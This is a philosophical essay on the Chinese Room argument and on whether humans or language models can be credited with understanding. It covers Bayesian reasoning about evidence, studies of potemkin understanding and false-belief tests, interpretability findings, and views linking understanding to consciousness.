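Searle concedes that a robot's humanlike behaviour would count as evidence of mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about the robot. He says we would assume that it had mental states like ours, which caused its behaviour, and an inner mechanism capable of producing those states. If we learned that it only runs a program, we would drop this assumption, so he takes the discovery to undermine the evidence from its behaviour.

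Searle gave two reasons for this. One is that we would no longer need to suppose that the robot has a mind. He wrote that if we could account for its behaviour in some other way, we would not attribute intentionality to it. This cannot be right as a general rule because, as Rachlin pointed out, it would also apply to people once scientists had fully explained the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly argued that the brain, too, works by manipulating things that are meaningless in themselves, such as neurotransmitter concentrations. We would say that a full explanation of the brain described how it enables people to understand, and a functionalist will say the same about an explanation of the robot's program.

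Searle's other reason is that the explanation involves a formal program. The same program could run on a computer, on a system of water pipes or in the head of an English speaker, so the physical properties of whatever runs it don't matter. Searle thinks that only something with the right physical causal powers can have intentionality, and that a program has none. If he is right, discovering that the robot runs a program is an excellent defeater, because we expected a mechanism that could produce understanding and found one that could not. But the claim that a program can't produce understanding is the conclusion of the Chinese Room argument. Someone who rejects that argument has no reason to change her mind about the robot merely because it runs a program, so Searle can't use the robot as separate support for his view.

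Learning that something "runs a program" is also not specific enough to rule out understanding, even for Searle, since he thinks people can be described as running any number of programs and still understand Chinese or English. In his example, we learn that the program entirely accounts for the robot's behaviour. A functionalist will want to know which program it is. If it is a table of stored replies, she will give up the attribution of understanding as readily as Searle does, without needing the Chinese Room. She may become more confident in the attribution if the program turns out to be a modest mind.

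We might not all react as Searle predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions science fiction stories in which characters are horrified to learn that someone's beloved is an android. The psychologist Steven Pinker recalled an episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone* in which the hero falls in love with an android despite knowing from the start what it is. Neither reaction would show whether the android understands what people say to it.

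### Trying the rule on ourselves

Block asked what he would say if people, himself included, turned out to process information exactly as his machine does. He wasn't sure. The word "intelligence" might refer to whatever people's minds do, in which case he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. He did not think this weakened his argument, since an atheist can admit that if he were God, then God would exist, and still be an atheist. Block added that cognitive psychologists have overwhelming evidence that we don't work by looking up strings, and that we can think of objections to his paper without anyone having stored them in our heads.

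This is a reasonable answer, but it shows how differently we treat machines and ourselves. If we opened a fluent robot and found a lookup table, most of us would decide that the robot had never understood anything. Many of us would instead decide that we had been wrong about lookup tables if we found one in our own heads, because we are more certain that we understand than we are of any theory about what understanding requires.

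Pinker ended his discussion of the Chinese Room with a science fiction story in which the roles are reversed and visitors from space judge whether humans think. Their anatomy is nothing like ours, and when they discover that human heads are full of meat, they cannot believe that we really think. They withdraw an attribution that our behaviour had supported because they have learned how we work, as Searle says we would do with the robot.

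We know that the visitors are mistaken. Searle can reply that they have only a prejudice against meat, whereas he has an argument against programs. But the visitors could borrow an argument from the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716), who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. He said that one would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. The visitors could say the same about an enlarged brain, in which they would see little more than squirts of chemicals. Searle relies on a similar reaction when he imagines the man following the program by turning valves on and off in water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and says that the man and the pipes obviously don't understand Chinese. Failing to see how the parts could add up to understanding leads to the wrong conclusion about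 brains, so it is weak evidence about pipes or programs. That leaves Searle with the man's own report that he doesn't understand, for which the visitors have no equivalent.

It is harder to decide whether someone understands when only part of them works like a computer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons put an artificial neuron beside each dead one, and Searle operates all of them by radio from his room, following a program and knowing nothing about Otto. Each replacement affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so Otto keeps talking as he always has. Pylyshyn had described a similar replacement with computer chips in 1980, and wrote that you would very likely keep speaking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. On Searle's rule, Otto's wife should at some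 point stop crediting him with understanding if she learns about the operations. It is hard to say when, because one artificial neuron is surely no reason to stop, and nothing she could notice would mark the point at which she should.

### Is a machine's understanding easier to establish than a person's?

Searle treats knowledge of a machine's workings as a reason to deny that it understands. The AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that the same knowledge can be a reason to say that the machine understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they conceded that Searle had refuted what they called logical strong AI, the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They defended a weaker claim, empirical strong AI, that a computer can be programmed to convincingly meet our ordinary criteria for understanding.

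They accepted that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and compared him to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to tap out the answers to sums but was responding to unconscious signals from his trainer. They thought that watching the man closely would expose him too. The comparison fits Block's chess player better. The horse fails without the trainer's signals, as the chess player does without his grandmasters. The man in the room gets no help from the people who ask the questions, so no change in their behaviour would make his answers worse. Watching him at work would only show us how he produces them, which we already know.

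Simon and Eisenstadt thought that settling whether a machine understands requires a testable definition of understanding. They took understanding a word to mean having an "intension" for it, roughly a way of determining what the word applies to. They examined three actual programs and argued that the programs had suitable intensions, learned by linking words to things detected by the senses. Because we can inspect such processes directly in a program but have to guess at them in people, they claimed that it is "easier to establish that a machine exhibits understanding" than that a human being does.

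If Simon and Eisenstadt's definition is correct, it would be odd to accept from a few remarks that a stranger connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, and then deny it of a machine in which we can trace the connection step by step. But Searle could trace the same steps and conclude the opposite, since he had already denied that adding a television camera would give the symbols any meaning. Inspecting the programs cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides could agree on every detail of how they work and still disagree about whether linking symbols to what the senses detect is enough for knowing what a word means.

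## Is the same answer equally good evidence from a person and from a machine?

A right answer is evidence of understanding only to the extent that it would be less likely without understanding. Suppose a pupil and a language model give a teacher the same right answer to the same question. The pupil's answer is strong evidence if a pupil who didn't understand would almost certainly have got the question wrong, but the model's is weak evidence if a program could easily have got it right without understanding. The teacher can then accept the consistency argument's premise that like evidence requires like attribution, apply one standard to both, and still reach different verdicts.

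### An example with invented numbers

These numbers are only illustrative. At first, the teacher thinks the pupil and the system each have a 0.5 probability of understanding the subject. If either one understands, it answers correctly with probability 0.9, which allows for occasional slips. A pupil who doesn't understand has to guess and is right with probability 0.01, but a system that doesn't understand has still learned from many answers to such questions and is right with probability 0.5.

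Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, tells the teacher what to think after a right answer. With even starting odds, the probability of understanding becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + q), where q is the probability of a right answer without understanding:

- For the pupil, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01) is about 0.99.
- For the system, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) is about 0.64.

The teacher used the same rule and starting odds for both. The answer counts in the system's favour too, but by much less, and the whole difference comes from q.

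More questions of the same kind won't help much, because if the system got the first one right by having learned how such answers usually go, it will probably get the next ten right the same way. A new kind of question is more useful. Suppose the teacher finds one so unlike anything in the system's training that, if the system doesn't understand, it has only a 0.01 probability of answering correctly, the same as a pupil who doesn't understand. A right answer then raises the probability that the system understands from 0.64 to about 0.99, matching the probability for the pupil after one question.

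A wrong answer to the new question lowers the probability that the system understands to about 0.15. The same mistake by the pupil lowers the probability that she understands only to about 0.90, because her first answer was such good evidence.

People will disagree about all of these numbers, especially the 0.5, and they may not accept even odds as a starting point either. Most teachers are already certain that a pupil can understand things. Searle would put the starting probability at zero for a system that had only its program to rely on, and no number of right answers can raise a probability of zero. The calculation is for people who think a machine might understand and want to know how strong its answers are as evidence.

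### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, the horse to which Simon and Eisenstadt compared the man in the room, lived in Berlin in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found out how Hans got his answers. Hans did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and badly when the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight. He had been tapping his hoof until he noticed small movements that people made without realising it.

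Hans tapped out answers as correct as a child's would have been. His audiences were impressed because they could think of no way for a horse to do this without arithmetic. Pfungst found that Hans could do it by watching the questioner, and then tested him in conditions where only arithmetic would work. A child who counted aloud while watching her teacher's face would deserve the same test, so the reasoning doesn't depend on prejudice against horses.

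*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Like the pupil with her list of primes, he may have memorised the answers, perhaps because the tutor reused questions.

### Systems trained on human text

Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text by people who understood what they were writing. In *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals* (2024), the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews think this weakens the evidence from what the models say, a difficulty they call the "gaming problem". Their subject is sentience, the capacity to have feelings, and they don't claim to have settled what language models understand.

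In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he was working on, was sentient. In Undark's interview *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch recalled the case as a sign of how easily such systems persuade people. A discussion of LaMDA in YFile (2023), a York University publication, explains why the model's descriptions of feelings are poor evidence. The training text contains plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so a program designed to write what a person might write will produce believable ones whether or not it feels anything, and without any intention to deceive.

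In another interview, IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch said that if a mouse behaves as though it has feelings, the best explanation is that it does. We don't have to worry that the mouse has learned what people find persuasive, so its behavior can be stronger evidence of feeling than a language model's words, even though the model can describe pain far better.

The discussion in YFile also suggests that it would be real evidence of feelings if a model kept returning to its own feelings whatever anyone asked, even when asked for advertising copy. We would not expect that behaviour from training to continue text in the usual way, so it would be harder to explain without feelings.

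The gaming problem is less serious for understanding than for sentience. To write a believable description of toothache, a system needs to know how people describe toothache, and it could easily know this without ever being in pain. To answer a new question about a story correctly, it needs to work out what follows from the story, and whatever enables it to do that may be at least part of what we mean by understanding the story. Training on human text is therefore a good alternative explanation for a report of pain, but a much less complete one for a correct answer to a question nobody has asked before.

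Repetition of training text is still a good explanation of many ordinary answers. Language models can reproduce some of that text word for word, and Lin recommends checking whether an output is a copy or near copy before concluding that the model merely repeated something. Pupils also learn from other people's answers, and nobody counts this against them. But a model has learned from far more answers than any pupil could read, so it is harder to find a question that it could not have seen in some form.

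### Potemkin understanding

Developers often test language models with exams written for people, such as the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies this. An exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

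Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions for which any interpretation a person might have that matches *f*\* on those questions matches it everywhere. A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must therefore have understood the concept. The same holds for language models if they might have only the interpretations that people might have. If models can misinterpret a concept in other ways, a model might answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

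In the teacher's example, a good exam keeps q low for people because its writers know the mistakes people make. They did not write it with a language model's mistakes in mind, so q may be much higher for a model.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe one case in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to write text that followed the scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it correctly said they didn't. The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers.

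To find out how common such cases are, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. Some of the material came from recent poetry competitions, economics PhD students and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

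| Task | Example | All models | Best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | about 28% | about 24% and 33% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which certain players have a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 40% | 29% and 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall classification result of 0.55. This is the error rate, about 28 per cent, doubled so that a model guessing between two options would score 1.

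These results show that a correct definition from one of these models was not a reliable sign that it could use the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models' mistakes are unlike people's, because Mancoridis and colleagues compared the two only by giving examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. A correct definition is not a perfect sign of understanding in people either, since some pupils can recite the definition of a prime number but have no idea whether 9 is prime. Many people who can explain iambic pentameter also lack the skill to write a line of it.

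They considered the first of these problems, that a student who can state the quadratic formula might also have to apply it a few times before we believed she understood it. They ran a simulation in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly to pass. A model that passed this stricter test was only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. This is better evidence for their claim than the gap between defining a concept and using it, because a person who had classified several examples correctly would usually classify others correctly too.

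They also checked whether models were consistent. A model produced an example of a concept, or something that was deliberately not an example, and then judged its own work in a separate conversation. Its judgement conflicted with what it had tried to produce in about 11 per cent of cases overall, ranging from under 2 per cent for GPT-o3-mini to 32 per cent for GPT-4o. A model that consistently applied a mistaken idea of a slant rhyme would have passed this test. The models that often failed it had no single stable idea of the concept, right or wrong.

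In a more general test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. They also graded answers that they had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must have been mistaken in these cases, and the test would miss any wrong answer that a model approved. But some of these mistakes may be slips rather than misunderstandings, since teachers sometimes misgrade answers on subjects they understand well. Testing people on the same task would show how much of the 31 per cent to attribute to slips.

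The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates do not describe the stronger models of 2026, but the argument about exams does not depend on those rates. A developer who reports that a new model has passed a medical exam still needs a reason to think the questions would catch the mistakes the model is likely to make.

### Changing the questions

Research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people think, shows how hard it is to find suitably new questions. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief tasks like Wimmer and Perner's. A character leaves an object in one place, somebody moves it while she is away, and the child has to say where she will look for it.

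Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review tests of language models on such tasks. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief tasks. Critics replied that the tasks came from published studies and were probably in its training text. Kosinski avoided this problem by having an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Chen and colleagues also wrote new tasks, and found that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on all of them.

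In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to standard tests of reasoning about beliefs that altered the right answer. In one test, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child or model has to realise that this person will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for such changes, as one would expect if it had learned how stories about mislabelled bags usually end.

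Pi and colleagues later offered a different explanation. They found that many of the mistakes came from the models failing to infer that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the mistakes disappeared. The models may therefore have been able to represent beliefs but unable to work out what the person would see, so a wrong answer can be as hard to interpret as a right one. Even so, the result doesn't show that the models understood the original story in full, because someone who did would know what a transparent bag is like.

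These studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and newer models have improved greatly on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), for example, a solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes these puzzles as intuitive for people but typically harder for language models. However, an early version of OpenAI's o3 had already scored 75.7 per cent on the original puzzles in December 2024, and scored higher with extra computing power.

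Success on unfamiliar puzzles is better evidence of understanding than success on familiar ones, because it makes rote learning a less plausible explanation. How much better depends on how unfamiliar the puzzles are. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear account of how different a question must be from earlier ones to count as new. Changing the names in a false-belief story is not enough. Requiring a question that resembles nothing the system has seen would be unfair, since people also do better on familiar kinds of problem.

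### Can we explain the understanding away?

Grzankowski and colleagues examined two general ways of arguing that language models lack the mental states they seem to have. One is to show that a model fails tasks it should manage if it had the ability in question, as with the student and his arithmetic. The other is to explain its answers by how it was trained or how it works, without mentioning mental states. They concluded that neither argument refutes every attribution of mental states to language models. Two of the four, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, work at Google, which makes such models.

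They agree that failures can be a reason to doubt that a model has an ability, but a failure is weak evidence if the model would probably have failed even with the ability. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks called tokens, so "strawberry" may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry", without the separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception rather than with thinking. In the teacher's example, a wrong answer lowered the probability that the system understood from 0.64 to 0.15, because a system that understood would have been wrong only one time in ten. If it would have been wrong nine times in ten because of how it receives the question, the probability falls only to about 0.62.

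People also fail in odd ways on things they understand. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The traditional solution is that the surgeon is his mother, but some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that it was the mother who died. We don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't understand questions, so to be consistent we should be careful about drawing that conclusion about models. But we needn't ignore the failures, particularly when a model makes many of them and they all suggest that it is matching the question to a familiar one.

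Explanations based on how a model works raise a problem that came up with Searle's robot. People often say that a language model doesn't reason because it "just predicts the next word". Grzankowski and colleagues cite the Chinese Room as the classic example of this kind of argument in computing. They reply that such an explanation removes the need to appeal to reasoning only if it competes with an explanation that does appeal to reasoning and is the better of the two.

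An answer can often be explained both by a mechanism and by reasoning. Rachlin had already objected to Searle that an account of someone's neurons doesn't show that she isn't thinking. Likewise, an account of a model's calculations need not show that it isn't reasoning. Predicting the next word can itself be a reasoning task. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to produce the conclusion of an argument. Training on such examples may have taught it to reason, or only how sentences about Socrates end, so the fact that it was trained to predict words doesn't settle whether it reasons.

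Explaining a language model's answers as word prediction may not be better, even if it is simpler. Every answer the model gives, right or wrong, results from predicting words, so we cannot use this explanation to predict which questions it will get wrong. If we suppose that the model can keep track of beliefs, we can predict that it will also manage other tasks about beliefs, and test that prediction. We can also derive predictions, such as Ullman's, from the hypothesis that the model has learned only superficial patterns, but that hypothesis is more specific than the claim that it predicts words.

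Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the two explanations sometimes compete. They think training on human descriptions of experience plausibly fully explains why models describe experiences, which leaves nothing for real experiences to explain. They therefore agree with Birch and Andrews about feelings but do not extend the argument to reasoning.

Other critics say that language models have the wrong kind of history to understand anything. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model produces text without any intention to communicate or any idea of what the reader is thinking, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people think by predicting what they write, and that later training on people's preferences makes this more plausible. They add that nobody knows enough about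 the mind to be confident about which histories understanding requires. This reply counters the claim that Bender and colleagues have proved their case, but it isn't evidence that any particular model represents what its readers think.

They propose "modest inflationism" instead of a general denial. When people readily attribute a mental state to language models, that gives us some reason to do the same, provided that a plausible theory of the state requires little of a system and we learn nothing that defeats this reason. For example, on one theory a belief is an inner state that represents something as being so and has the right effects on what the system does. They count knowledge, belief and desire among these less demanding states, but are much more cautious about consciousness.

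The paper does not put understanding in either group, and philosophers would disagree about where it belongs. A functionalist may see it as an inner state much like a belief. Harnad thinks that thoughts get their meaning from what it is like to have them, so understanding would require as much as consciousness does. People who accept everything in the paper can therefore still disagree about whether to credit a language model with understanding.

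### What researchers have found inside language models

The teacher in the example had to guess how likely it was that the system could answer correctly without understanding. Researchers can sometimes do better by finding out how a system produced its answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Beckmann and Queloz review results from this field as evidence about understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they look for three kinds of connection: between different descriptions of the same thing, between things and facts about them, and between many facts and one principle.

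Their main example of the first kind comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside it, called a feature, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge is named in different languages, described indirectly or shown in pictures. The feature's strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. The model normally said it had no physical form, but when the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked about its form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

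This experiment matters because a feature might respond to the bridge without affecting what the model says. Researchers who scanned the brains of unresponsive patients had to learn from healthy volunteers what a pattern of activity meant. With a language model, researchers can also change the pattern and see how the answers change. The result shows that the model uses the feature when it writes about the bridge, but not that it knows what a bridge is.

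For the second kind, they cite Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening Li and colleagues had removed from its training data. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening. A list of past moves doesn't directly show which discs are where, because a single move can turn over many discs.

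Li and colleagues trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from Othello-GPT's inner activity. Its error rate was as low as 1.7 per cent. Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes also worked when trained to detect "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. This made it less likely that the first probe had reconstructed the board from activity that did not really represent it. Both groups also changed the model's inner record of the board, and the model then made moves that were legal on the altered board. It was evidently using the record and not just repeating common sequences of moves. Towards the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely on the record less and to use simpler rules of thumb.

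The third kind of connection involves a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised the examples in its training set and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get almost all the others right too.

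The researchers found out how. The network treats each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full turn. Rotating by 55 steps and then by 71 brings it round to the same point as rotating by 13. In effect, it uses the standard formulas for adding angles, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The network then compares the result with every possible answer and picks the best match. Nearby answers match almost as well, so it repeats the calculation with circles that turn at different speeds and combines the results. Only the right answer matches well at every speed. When the researchers disabled other parts of the network at different stages of training, they saw this method developing while the network still relied on memorised answers. Those answers later disappeared because the training penalised the network for using more and larger connections than it needed.

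Beckmann and Queloz describe this as a change from rote memorisation to understanding a principle. The network certainly did stop relying on memorisation, which shows that training on examples doesn't always produce a store of examples, but whether the change amounts to understanding is disputable. An adding machine also uses a general method that works for new numbers, and Searle gave it as a clear case of something that understands nothing. The pupil who adds fractions by a memorised recipe has a general method too. Unlike either of them, the network found its method itself, which is close to what Block wanted before he would credit a machine with intelligence of its own. But the network can only add numbers modulo 113, and many people would want it to connect addition with something else before they called this understanding.

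There are also scientific reasons for caution. Othello-GPT and the addition network are small and perform narrow tasks, although researchers have found specialised mechanisms in large models as well. The main technique for finding features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge is controversial because some of the features it identifies may be products of the technique itself. Keller and Eisenmann, who are sympathetic to the idea that models have some form of cognition, still say that such methods are far from explaining everything language models do.

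Researchers inspecting models have also found that a single model uses methods of very different quality, often at the same time. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 estimates that the sum is about 92, separately works out that it ends in 5, and combines the two to get 95. Merullo and colleagues removed parts of a model and found that it became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. Other researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms often override its results when the premises are implausible. A model may then reject a valid argument about apples being institutions and accept an equally valid one about apples being fruit. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and correcting it.

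For this reason, Beckmann and Queloz hold that behaviour that justifies attributing understanding to a person may not justify attributing it to a language model. Even if they are right about what understanding is, finding a good mechanism in a model does not show that the model used it for a particular answer. A researcher would have to check how the model produced that answer, and the model might still answer a similar question from memory.

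## Is the dispute about how we know, or about what understanding is?

Two researchers could trace every step by which a language model produced an answer and still disagree about whether it understood the question. They would have the same evidence but different views of what understanding is. Searle thought that the Other Minds Reply is about how we know that other people understand, when the problem is what we attribute to them when we say that they do.

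### Searle's short answer

Searle answered the other-minds reply in a single paragraph. He argued that when we attribute cognitive states to other people, we can't be attributing just computational processes and their output, because these can exist without the cognitive state. He added that it is no answer to "feign anesthesia", an old gibe at behaviourists, whose theory seemed to require them to pretend they felt nothing. He thought cognitive scientists have to take for granted that minds are real and that we can know about them, just as physicists do with physical objects.

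His argument has three steps:

1. When we say that someone understands Chinese, we attribute a certain state to her.
2. The right computational processes can occur, and produce the right output, in something that is not in that state.
3. So the state does not consist just in those processes and their output.

The conclusion follows, and Searle can accept it while agreeing that good answers in Chinese are excellent evidence of understanding. But his only support for the second step is the Chinese Room. Supporters of the Systems Reply will say that the room as a whole understands Chinese, and Rey can say that the processes are the wrong ones. Searle's answer gives neither a new reason to change their minds.

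The Other Minds Reply can even count against the second step. If fluent answers are good evidence of understanding in general, the room's answers are some evidence that something in the room understands. Searle has to say that what we know about the room outweighs this evidence.

The comparison with physics is a fair answer to anyone who defends machines by doubting whether other people have minds, but it is limited. Just as an astronomer who takes physical objects for granted still has to find out whether a particular star has a planet, a cognitive scientist who takes minds for granted still has to find out which things have them.

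Searle focused on what understanding is because he took strong AI to be a theory about that. On his account, its supporters hold that intentionality consists in running the right program, with the right input and output. We credit a humanlike robot with a mind because of how it looks and behaves, usually without knowing what program it runs. Searle rightly concluded that our willingness to credit the robot does not support a theory about programs. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, objects that the Chinese Room argument is irrelevant if its target is the claim that computers can think or already do. A computer might understand Chinese even if its understanding did not consist in running a program.

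### A fever and an infection

A high temperature is good evidence of an infection, but the infection itself is microbes multiplying in the body. Heatstroke can raise someone's temperature without an infection, and an infected patient may have no fever. A nurse who knows only that two patients have the same high temperature should suspect an infection equally in both, even if only one is infected.

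Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, used diseases to argue against logical behaviourism, the view that we can translate talk about mental events into talk about actual and possible behaviour. Doctors recognised polio by its symptoms before anyone found the virus. Once it was found, they said that some patients who had shown all the symptoms but did not have the virus had never had polio. Putnam thought it went against common sense to say that the word "polio" had changed its meaning from a set of symptoms to a particular infection. If it had, earlier doctors would have been wrong to say that a virus caused polio, since the symptoms sometimes had other causes, and a doctor who suspected that a patient with every textbook symptom did not have polio would have been contradicting himself. Putnam thought it was better to define a disease as whatever normally causes certain symptoms, and that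 "pain" works in much the same way. We explain the word by mentioning winces and cries, but it refers to what normally causes them.

If "understanding" also works like this, we can learn the word from what people say and do and later discover that something that gives the same answers does not understand. Searle needs this to be possible. But if the normal cause of sensible answers in people turns out to be a computation, a machine that carried out the same computation would understand too. Putnam became one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind that Searle attacked.

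A critic who thinks that behaving in the right ways leaves no further question about understanding has to hold that understanding is like being able to ride a bicycle. If a girl can ride uphill, in traffic and in the rain, it makes no sense to wonder whether she can really ride, because her riding is not a symptom of a hidden condition, as a patient's paralysis is of polio.

*Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language* describes what this commits a behaviourist to. Suppose someone says that Jones shows all the symptoms of anger but may not really be angry. If no expected sign of anger is missing, and nothing Jones does counts as evidence that he is not angry, the behaviourist has to say the remark makes no sense. Most people would think it makes sense, since Jones might be a very good actor. Most people also accept Block's similar example about intelligence, in which a lookup-table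 machine behaves intelligently without being intelligent.

A functionalist can accept that good answers are only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection, because she also thinks that inner causes matter. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* says functionalists are committed to the claim that anything functionally like us in the relevant respects is psychologically like us. She therefore denies only that something could have all the right inner causes and effects and still not understand. For her, those causes and effects settle whether it understands, just as finding microbes multiplying in a patient's lungs settles whether he is infected. An interpretivist, by contrast, denies that there is any fact about understanding beyond what a correct interpretation of the behaviour would attribute.

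### What else do we attribute?

If understanding is more than behaviour and computation, Searle needs to explain what else it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he also needs to explain what justifies attributing it to people. The psychologist Howard Gardner agreed with Searle that the room does not understand, but thought Searle needed to give a more precise account of intentionality. Gardner held that until Searle did so, it was an open question whether AI could produce intentionality.

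Searle credits apes and dogs with intentionality because of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. Both reasons also apply to other people, so his case for attributing understanding to them does not rest only on a presupposition about our own species, which critics object might be false or merely useful.

Searle finds it harder to say what he is attributing. In 1980 he asked what he has when he reads English that he lacks when he reads Chinese. His "obvious answer" was that he knows what the English means, but he recognised that this only raised the question of what knowing it consists in. He later said that he understands English because he is an organism with a certain biological structure, which can produce perception, action, understanding and learning. This tells us what causes his understanding but not what it is, just as saying that damp air produces rust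 doesn't tell us what rust is. Pylyshyn complained that Searle wrote as if intentionality were a substance that the brain secretes.

Other philosophers have tried to answer the question by appealing to causes outside the head. On one such theory, something has the concept of a kiwi if it represents kiwis with an inner state that has the right causal connection to them. Dretske thought that the state also needs the right history, through natural selection or learning. On his view, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of you, the copy would seem to have beliefs but have none. These theories are consistent with Searle's claim that behaviour isn't enough, but they also imply that a machine could understand if it had the right connections or had learned in the right way. Searle rejected them and continued to link meaning with consciousness.

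### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle's 1980 article hardly mentions consciousness, but his later work makes it central. He used "intrinsic" for the intentionality that thoughts have without anyone interpreting them, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified it with conscious intentionality. In 1992 he wrote that the mind consists of "qualia", or subjective conscious experiences, "right down to the ground". By 2010 he described the Chinese Room as a demonstration that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality".

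The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support this change. The man in the room is conscious the whole time, so a lack of consciousness can't be why he fails to understand Chinese. At most, he lacks a conscious grasp of what the symbols mean. Searle also seems to require only that a state be able to become conscious, which is why he can say that a sleeping person still understands English.

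Critics accused Searle of returning to Descartes's idea of a soul separate from the body. He answered that brain processes cause consciousness and that consciousness is a feature of the brain. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, Searle (2014) made a similar accusation against strong AI, which he said treats the mind as formal and abstract, and not as part of the natural world.

The philosopher Terence Horgan agreed with Searle about consciousness. In a 2013 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the real moral of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality requires "internal states with intrinsic phenomenal character that is inherently intentional". The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Phenomenal Intentionality*, philosophers with views of this kind think that every intentional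 state either is a conscious experience or is importantly related to one.

Horgan and Tienson illustrated the idea with someone who sees a red pen on a table and, a bit behind it, a chair with red arms. The red looks like a property of objects in particular places. Being about the pen seems to be part of what the experience is like, since you don't first experience redness and then work out that it has something to do with a pen. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, describes a view on which intentionality begins with experiences of the right kind and can then pass to things that have no experiences. On this view, the symbols in a computer could be about hamburgers only in the derived way that the words on a menu are.

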